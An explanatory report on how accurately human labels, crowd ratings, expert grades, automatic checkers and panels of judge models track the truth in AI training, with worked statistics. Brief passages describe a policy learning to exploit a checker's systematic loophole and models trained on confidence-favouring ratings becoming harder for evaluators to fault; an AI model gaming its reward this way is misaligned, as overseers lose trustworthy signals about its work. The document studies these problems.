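# How accurately human labels and synthetic data track the truth in model training

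## What it means for training data to track the truth

Developers train AI models on examples that indicate what a good output looks like, such as through a label, a rating, an answer key or a reference text. These come from people, programs and other AI models, all of which make mistakes. Researchers who study label quality measure how often each source errs and on which items, and how the mistakes affect the trained model's behaviour. They borrow terms from diagnostic testing, where a test can miss a disease or report one that is absent, and from the theory of knowledge.

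A labeller is the person, program or model that assigns a label to an item. Ground truth is the correct answer for that item, and it has to be independent of the labeller being assessed, since otherwise the labeller would be judged against its own answers.

### Where labels enter training

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its training has several stages, and each gets its labels from a different source.

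The appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes pretraining on raw text, usually from web crawls, books and articles. The model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. The target is the token that actually follows in the text, not a label written by a person, so training teaches the model to predict the false sentences on a web page as well as the true ones.

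*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one open recipe in which supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token prediction to pairs of a prompt and a response. The response acts as the label, including any mistakes it contains. If a model wrote the response, the pair is synthetic data, a term that covers any training example, label or rating that comes from a model.

In preference training, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training, or policy, then writes new responses and shifts towards those that the reward model scores highly. Humans may contribute little to this process. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, included a stage called RLHF that used no new human labels and took every score from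 a reward model that others had already published.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker may compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests. In some setups, it is a judge model, a language model that grades responses. A checker can make mistakes even with a perfect answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a string-matching program that may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

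### Kinds of ground truth

To call a label wrong, one needs something to hold it against, and what is available varies a great deal from task to task.

Training data can be checked against the truth most reliably in mathematics. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, chose arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for their experiments on faulty checkers because anyone can compute the right answers, which let them count every error they had planted. For proofs, programs such as Lean, called proof assistants, verify every step of a formal argument. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The statement may still fail to capture the intended problem, and audits of proof benchmarks have found some statements that are vacuous and others that nobody could prove.

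In other cases, the answer comes from observing what happens, such as whether a program crashes or a forecast event occurs. These observations are hard to dispute, but they cover only what someone checked. Unit tests, for example, run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, leaving all other inputs untested.

For many tasks, the best available truth is experts' careful judgment. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. No test can establish whether advice to a student is valid, so human experts classified every item of feedback from six models. The work on five of the six took an estimated 200 person-hours. A set like this is a trusted sample, meaning a small collection of items whose labels have been checked carefully enough to serve as ground truth.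 Some of the experts' decisions could still have gone the other way. They counted redundant remarks, such as an explanation of code that needed none, as valid. There were 145 of these among roughly 6,000 items, and counting them as invalid would raise the share of invalid feedback from about 7.6% to 10%.

Tasks that look clear-cut can involve a similar decision. If a student reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, the solution is correct for a developer who wants right answers. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting it is an error for a developer who wants valid reasoning. The ground truth depends on the question being asked, so someone has to decide on the question first.

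Some questions have no single answer, such as which of two poems is better or whether a joke is offensive. In *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers and argue that the field habitually mistakes cultural difference for random error. They think annotation should map the range of human views instead of seeking one right label. This seems right for questions of taste and offence, where an error rate has no meaning, though what share of a population finds a joke offensive is a factual question with a definite answer. The argument is much weaker for questions such as whether a sum is correct or a program crashes. Preference comparisons are awkward because they mix matters of taste with matters of fact. An annotator who picks the better of two replies to a medical question is judging tone and accuracy at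 once.

### Error rates and Youden's J

Where a correct answer exists, a grader's false positive rate is the share of wrong items that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct items that the grader rejects. Accuracy, the overall share of right verdicts, does not show the two rates separately.

Two graders judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. One approves every answer without reading it. The other reads each answer and has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 15%.

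| | Blanket approver | Careful grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 900) | 900 | 765 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | 0 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85.5% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 15% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.75 |

On accuracy the blanket approver wins. Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, puts them the other way round:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

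A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader whose verdicts carry no information has J = 0. A negative J means the grader approves incorrect answers at a higher rate than correct ones, so reversing its verdicts would help. Accuracy depends on the share of answers that are correct, but J does not. If the same two graders judge a batch in which only 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the blanket approver's accuracy drops to 50% and the careful grader's is 87.5%, while their J values stay the same.

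Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show where J comes from when graders serve to compare models. Let x be the share of a model's answers that are correct. The grader will accept a share

(1 − false negative rate) · x + false positive rate · (1 − x)

so a true difference of Δx between two models shows up as J · Δx. With one model at 90% correct and another at 80%, the careful grader accepts 77.5% and 70% of their answers: a gap of ten points has shrunk to 7.5, but the order survives. The blanket approver reports 100% for both. Collot and colleagues also describe a real choice between two judges of safety violations, where violations made up 8.3% of the sample. The judge with 90% accuracy had a J of 0.49 and caught 57% of the violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy had a J of 0.61 and caught 76%.

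Some real graders are not far from the blanket approver. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models grade the feedback on student programs, and found that most accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. A grader at exactly those two figures has a J of 0.21. Its accuracy would be about 91%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything, because so little of the feedback was invalid. The study covers one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but any weak grader can score a high accuracy when invalid items are this rare.

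J has a limit of its own, in that it weighs the two kinds of error equally. A developer may not. Suppose the careful grader is filtering training data: the accepted pile holds 775 answers and only 10 of them are wrong, but the rejected pile holds 225 and 135 of those were correct. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how scarce correct answers are and how much harm a wrong one does. (Agreement between graders is a different quantity again, since two blanket approvers agree perfectly.)

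### Tracking as a counterfactual property

Only one of the two graders would have answered differently had the facts been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of knowledge on this idea. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter of a 1981 book, Nozick (1988) says that a true belief tracks the truth when the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true.

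A label tracks the truth to the degree that it changes when the truth changes. The blanket approver would still approve a correct answer if a changed digit made it wrong, so it got 900 of 1,000 verdicts right only because 900 of the answers were correct. The careful grader accepts 85% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and J is the difference between those rates, 0.75.

J is measured only on the items at hand, though, and the counterfactual requires slightly more. A grader who approves any answer longer than a page will get a high J if the correct answers in the set happen to be long and the wrong ones short, even though the grader never assessed whether any of them were true. A stricter test is to change only whether an answer is true, keeping its length, layout and tone the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

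The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that most epistemologists now reject the idea that a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. They reject it mainly because it seems to imply that a man can know he has hands but cannot know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon. This objection matters little for training data, because we can ask whether a grader's verdicts respond to the facts without settling whether the grader knows anything.

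### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two graders with the same error rate can affect training quite differently, depending on which responses they misgrade. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the truth, it does not depend on the item or the response, and systematic if it depends on some property of either, such as a format or a keyword.

School marking can produce both random and systematic errors. An examiner makes random errors if, when copying results into a register, they type "pass" for "fail" once in fifty entries, regardless of the pupil or their answers. An examiner who takes marks off correct answers for untidy handwriting makes systematic errors, because the same pupils lose marks every time.

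Suppose an examiner passes any wrong answer that opens with a confident sentence, and pupils find out. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the grader and the learner, since a loophole that no pupil finds does no damage. If one wrong answer in ten opens confidently in September, this examiner's false positive rate is 10%, the same as that of a colleague who passes one wrong answer in ten by accident. By June the whole class may have picked up the habit, which would raise the examiner's rate to nearly 100% while the colleague's stayed at 10%. J measured in September would not predict this change. Egashira and colleagues also criticize J as a measure of checkers because it does not capture the systematic nature of their errors.

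Whether more data helps also depends on whether errors are independent or shared. If three graders each make random, independent errors on 10% of items, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three instead dislike untidy handwriting, the majority is as unfair as any one of them, and adding more graders with the same bias would not help. A model trained on their marks can learn that bias along with the subject. Reinforcement learning can also amplify a checker's rare mistakes. The policy generates its own responses and moves towards whatever earns reward, so if the checker wrongly rewards a kind of response that is rare early in training, the policy can end up producing mostly that kind.

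For automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The rate still matters because, under random errors, J scales how fast the policy learns, and with a fixed training budget slower learning can mean a worse model. Human labels, preference ratings and synthetic examples each contain their own mix of errors, often with no answer key to check them against. Assessing each source requires working out which of its errors average out, which the model copies, and which training amplifies.

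## How accurate human labels are

People who collect human labels write instructions, recruit labellers, set the pay and time limit, and decide which labels to accept. Each of these decisions affects how often the labels are wrong and whether the errors are random or systematic.

### How a label is made

For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge 400 pairs of texts. Each pair consisted of a factual passage and a statement, and three workers decided whether the statement was consistent with the passage.

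The instructions defined a statement as inconsistent if it contained anything that the passage did not support. A worker who instead judges whether the statement is true will make a systematic error, accepting every statement that is true but unsupported. Instructions also affect what workers pay attention to. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had some workers check chatbot answers for a list of errors and give each answer an overall score, while others gave only the score. The scores from workers with the checklist followed the errors more closely, though this may be partly because they kept their scores consistent with what they had already marked.

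Label accuracy also depends on what the labeller knows. Nahum and colleagues required workers to be in the US, the UK or Australia and to have at least 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate. None of these requirements tests whether someone can spot a contradiction. Workers who judged many pairs were more accurate, either because they learned or because careful people stayed on, but most workers left after a few.

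The researchers spent about 48 cents per accepted label, counting two small pilots. Workers paid per label can earn more per hour by reading less, and many seem to have done so. They had six minutes for each pair and took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, so they probably weren't rushing because of the time limit. Accepted submissions averaged three minutes, which implies an average of about 1 minute 40 seconds for the rejected ones.

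Workers also had to write a short explanation of each verdict. The researchers read every submission, rejected 49.2% of them and sent those pairs to other workers, repeating this for about five rounds. They typically rejected a submission because its explanation was meaningless, was pasted from another item or contradicted the verdict. This kind of review catches workers who did not try, but it is unlikely to catch one who reads the passage, overlooks a wrong date and writes a sensible explanation of why everything matches.

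After all this, the majority vote of the three workers matched the experts' labels barely better than chance. The majority labeled 75.8% of pairs "consistent", compared with only about 37% in the original datasets. When all three workers called a pair consistent, they were wrong 37.9% of the time according to both the original label and the experts. Workers who miss a contradiction all make the same mistake of labeling the pair "consistent", so a vote among three hurried readers does not cancel it.

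Nahum and colleagues deliberately chose untrained workers, and trained ones may do much better. But stricter selection alone may not be enough to get accurate labels. Nahum and colleagues also examined an older set of news summary ratings by workers who each had 10,000 approved tasks. These workers agreed with each other fairly well, but their ratings barely correlated with the experts'.

### Error rates in published datasets

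*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten of the most widely used datasets. A program flagged improbable labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The true error rate could be higher than 3.3%, because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

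Nahum and colleagues later sampled 160 pairs from each of four datasets of text pairs. Where language models' labels differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the pair without seeing either label. The table lists their results under five results from the 2021 study.

| Dataset | Items | Year of study | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 2021 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 2021 | 0.54% |
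| IMDB | Film reviews | 2021 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 2021 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 2021 | 10.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 2024 | 6.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims and Wikipedia evidence | 2024 | 8.1% |
| MNBM | Summaries of news articles | 2024 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies based on a source | 2024 | 21.2% |

The samples in the 2024 study were small, so the rates for the full datasets could be lower. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 3.0% for PAWS and 15.8% for BEGIN.

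People rarely misread a digit, but they often miss an unsupported detail in a summary. Northcutt and colleagues found fewer errors in datasets that people had curated closely than in those collected more automatically. But the two worst datasets in the table, MNBM and BEGIN, used a process that usually counts as careful. For each dataset, three annotators trained through two pilot studies and then settled each label by majority vote. In one BEGIN item, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" is labeled inconsistent, although the source introduces Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

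Some of these errors may have arisen when a later benchmark merged two of the BEGIN annotators' three categories of replies into "inconsistent".

The 2,916 label errors counted in ImageNet also include more than plain mistakes. The workers agreed on a single better label for 1,428 of them. For another 597 they thought that both the original label and the suggested alternative were right, for 293 that neither was, and for the remaining 598 they reached no majority. Northcutt and colleagues add that a correction was sometimes wrong even when all five workers agreed on it. They describe most of the errors as systematic, since people confuse things that look alike and are more likely to label a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player.

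Experts also overlook problems. The two researchers who judged the text pairs agreed on 75.7% of them at first and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. These were the harder pairs, where a model had disagreed with the label. Of the verdicts that changed during the discussion, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one researcher had found a problem that the other had overlooked. When the crowd workers made errors, they also tended to label inconsistent pairs "consistent".

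With the corrected labels, GPT-4's measured accuracy on the four datasets rose from 73% to 83%. An increase was almost certain because the experts reviewed only pairs where the models, including GPT-4, disagreed with the original label. Corrections could therefore only move labels towards the models' answers. Mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared stayed in the data, so the error rates in the table are probably too low.

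### Assertive answers and missed errors

Rating a chatbot's answer is harder than naming the animal in a photograph because the rater has to judge accuracy and tone together. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how contractors rate answers for OpenAI. Hundreds of them read real users' prompts, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. If a contractor misunderstands the request, the mistake affects every rating they give for that prompt. The instruction guide asks for responses that are helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters can judge warmth by reading the response, but they may need to look things up to judge accuracy.

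In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, one group of workers on Prolific, another marketplace for paid tasks, checked 900 texts for ten types of error. Most of the texts came from language models. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the user's request) lowered it much less.

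The second experiment tested whether tone affects which errors people find. Five language models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. For some answers, the researchers added a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use short, simple words as if talking to a child, or to use long words and technical terms. The models produced 1,500 answers in total, including those with no added instruction. Different groups of workers scored the quality of the answers, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The last group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

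A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table compares the share of answers in which they found errors with the share in which the crowd did, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
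|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd missed most factual errors whatever the tone, and more of them when the answer sounded confident. If the researchers' rates hold for all the answers, the crowd accepted at least 43% of the factually wrong answers in the cautious style, 79% of those with no style instruction and 91% of those in the authoritative style. These false positive rates are minimums because they assume that every answer the crowd flagged was wrong.

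The crowd also ranked the styles incorrectly, finding the most factual errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. A developer who relied on the crowd to choose between the cautious and authoritative styles would have picked the one with more errors.

Complexity had less effect on the crowd's count of factual errors, which hardly changed between simple and complex language, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers and 10.5% of the authoritative ones, while the crowd found it in only 3.2% and 1.2%. Neither tone nor complexity made a significant difference to how often the crowd reported contradictions, irrelevant material or bad formatting.

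Workers probably missed factual errors partly because checking for them takes effort. The instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for checking two answers, each against a list of error types, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a pair took less than three minutes. A worker who has no time to look up a claim has to judge it some other way, and it is easy to go by how confident it sounds.

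First impressions also seem to affect how workers judge accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, which made the answer irrelevant but no less true. The workers rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found faults to match. Similarly, they may decide that an authoritative answer is good and then find fewer faults in it.

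The researchers' own counts are the weak point of the study. They had a hypothesis about the result, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. They also checked only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly six answers against fourteen and could be partly due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% within the authoritative style is much harder to explain away. The models date from 2023, and newer ones make different mistakes, but people missed the errors for reasons that have more to do with human readers than with those models.

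A study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, from the same year, supports the same conclusion. Hosking and colleagues report that people in the study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. Training on ratings from people who prefer confident answers can also make models sound more confident, which can make their mistakes harder for evaluators to spot.

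### When experts do the grading

Experts should rely less on tone when they judge an answer, and several studies from 2026 had physicians grade language models' medical answers. The one that comes closest to measuring accuracy is *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), in which three physicians made 1,296 separate judgments about one model's answers. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. By this standard the physicians were right 92.3% of the time on average. The standard is still only medical opinion, and physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly.

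Other studies compare physicians with each other, which gives a minimum for their error rate. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical test set, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. If each item has one right answer, at least one of them was wrong on the other 24.4%, so their average error rate was at least 12.2%. They may also both have been wrong on some of the items where they agreed.

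In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on between 80.1% and 89.1% of answers, depending on which model had written them. They agreed most often, at 89.1%, when grading a model that answered only 13.6% of the questions correctly, so two graders who rejected nearly every answer would have agreed about as often.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of such splits in a much larger collection. It contained 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion, usually with two physicians per case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusual graders do not explain it.

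The odds that physicians disagreed were more than twice as high when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine uncertainty in medicine made no measurable difference. This suggests that some errors arise because two physicians make different assumptions about the same missing details, and that a better-written case would prevent those errors. Most errors would remain, though, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

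Expertise helps even less when what is being judged is hard to define. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied expert ratings of classroom teaching and found very low reliability, meaning that a teacher's score depended heavily on things other than the teaching. Both human and model ratings also had racial biases. Hardy warns that poor labels can hide problems in the models too. Some models seemed to rate teaching better than humans do on standard measures, but not all of those results held after Hardy accounted for the unreliable labels.

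*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a study in which Bergin and colleagues had 1,324 evaluators rate four ten-minute classroom videos at the end of their training. The evaluators were highly accurate as a group, but individual accuracy varied considerably. A label used to train a model often comes from one person or a handful, so a large group's accuracy can be a poor guide to the label's accuracy.

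### Labellers who use AI or stop trying

All these figures measure human accuracy only if the human did the work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarizing task and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text. That figure may not hold for ratings, because summarizing is a writing task, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Nahum and colleagues were still concerned enough about labellers using language models to disable copying on their labelling page.

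The problem has since appeared among contractors who help train commercial models. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted using it and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes from the project anyone it catches.

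Contractors who review other people's work rely largely on judgment to catch chatbot use. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, they may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so someone who asks a chatbot only for a score is probably harder to catch.

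A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either paid no attention and chose responses at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

These accounts come from a few anonymous people. They show that such things happen, but not how often or how many errors result. The effect on the data depends on how the labeller cheats. Suppose that careful raters pick the better of two responses 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the figure for the whole group falls to 77%. If that rater instead picks the worse response on purpose, and recognizes it as well as the others do, the figure falls to 74%. Enough independent raters can still outvote either kind of cheat, but people who copy their ratings from the same chatbot are likely to share its mistakes.

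## What agreement between labellers shows about accuracy

Most sets of human labels have no answer key, so developers often judge them by how well the labellers agree. Measuring agreement requires only that a second person label the same items. How much agreement reveals about accuracy depends on whether the labellers make mistakes independently.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by coincidence. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

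κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each accepted as many answers as before but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Suppose two graders judge 100 answers:

| | Grader 2 accepts | Grader 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
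| Grader 1 accepts | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Grader 1 rejects | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each grader accepted half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

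This formula does not include the correct labels. Suppose two graders have to decide whether a passage supports each of 100 statements, but both misread the instructions and instead judge whether each statement is true. The passages support 50 statements, all of them true. The other 50 are unsupported, but 40 of them are also true. Both graders accept the same 90 statements and reject the same 10, so their kappa is a perfect 1. They are right about only 60 statements, with a false positive rate of 80% and a Youden's J of 0.2.

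Two careful graders who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on about 82 of the 100 statements (0.9² + 0.1²), giving a kappa of 0.64. A developer who chose between the two pairs by kappa would pick the pair that misread the instructions.

When errors are independent, kappa carries information about accuracy. If half of the items are correct and both graders have the same accuracy on correct and wrong items, kappa equals J squared, so the careful pair's J of 0.8 gives a kappa of 0.64. Two graders who were right only 10% of the time would also have a kappa of 0.64, so inferring accuracy from kappa requires assuming that the graders do better than chance.

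Developers can also raise kappa by dropping labellers who disagree with the rest, a practice that Munir and colleagues criticize. If the dropped labeller is the only one who understood the instructions, the labels become less accurate even though agreement rises.

### Majority votes and correlated errors

The usual case for asking several people rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, adding voters makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With five labellers who are each 80% accurate, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

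10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If five labellers are each 80% accurate, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each labeller is right less than half the time. With five labellers who are each 40% accurate, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

Labellers can lose the benefit of voting even if they don't copy each other, because some items mislead everyone. Suppose each of the five labellers is 95% accurate on four fifths of the items and 20% accurate on the misleading rest. Each is still 80% accurate overall. The majority is right on 99.9% of the plain items but only 5.8% of the misleading ones, or 81.1% overall. The gain from voting falls from 14 percentage points to about one.

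A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The number of effective votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. In the example with misleading items, the correlation between any two labellers' errors is 0.56, so five votes equal about 1.5 independent ones. Hiring more labellers helps little, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, five labellers give 1.9 effective votes, nine give 2.1 and a hundred give just under 2.5.

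### Panels of judge models

Developers sometimes replace a single judge model with a panel, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the truth.

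For each model, Kohli marked every item 1 if the model's verdict differed from the human majority and 0 if it matched, then calculated the correlation between the marks for each of the 36 pairs of models. Effective votes measure how independent the models' errors are, so two models that agree only because both are usually right do not count as correlated. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine votes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

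Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. The table gives the results for MNLI, two similar collections and RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

| Test set | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
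| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model roughly matched or beat the panel every time, though a developer would need correct answers to identify it. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them.

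Using human labels as the truth is a weakness here, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people. At least 80% of the human labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. If the crowd was wrong about an item and the models were right, the measure counts that as an error the models share. But this probably explains only a small part of the result. The panel was still worth just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items, and the lowest figure of all came from RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key. Human panels came out at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but that comparison is less reliable because the human votes came from the same labels that defined the truth.

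Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the options made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603.

Companies have since released stronger models, but there is little reason to expect these models' errors to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

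The 33% baseline is probably too low. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general. Two unrelated models will often choose the same wrong answer when it attracts models much more than the others do. This matters for explaining why models fail together, but shared errors harm a majority vote equally whatever their cause.

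Questions about law show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes from this that the models collectively know the answers. That conclusion seems too generous, since if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

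### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

When labellers differ in skill, a plain majority vote gives a careless one as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, and people who collect labels for AI now use it widely. It works as follows:

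1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and calculate each labeller's confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each possible label to items of each true kind. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it contains the false positive and false negative rates. Also calculate how common each true label is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
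4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, and stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal grade 200 answers, half of which are correct. Ann is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Cal are each right 70% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. The algorithm receives only their votes. Ann agrees with the majority on 178 answers, and Ben and Cal on 158 each, so step 2 estimates Ann's accuracy at 89% and the others' at 79%.

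As an example of step 3, suppose that Ann accepts an answer and the other two reject it. If the answer is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. The answer therefore has a 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069) = 36% chance of being correct, although the majority rejected it. The table shows the result for each of the four kinds of vote.

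| Who disagrees with the other two | Answers | Chance that the majority is right: after one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 94 | 99% | 99% |
| Ben | 42 | 89% | 95% |
| Cal | 42 | 89% | 95% |
| Ann | 22 | 64% | 22% |

By the third round, Ann is slightly more likely to be right than the two who outvote her. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", eventually brings the estimates to the true accuracies of 95% and 70%, because the vote counts in this example fit them exactly. The final labels are 95% accurate, compared with 88.9% for a majority vote.

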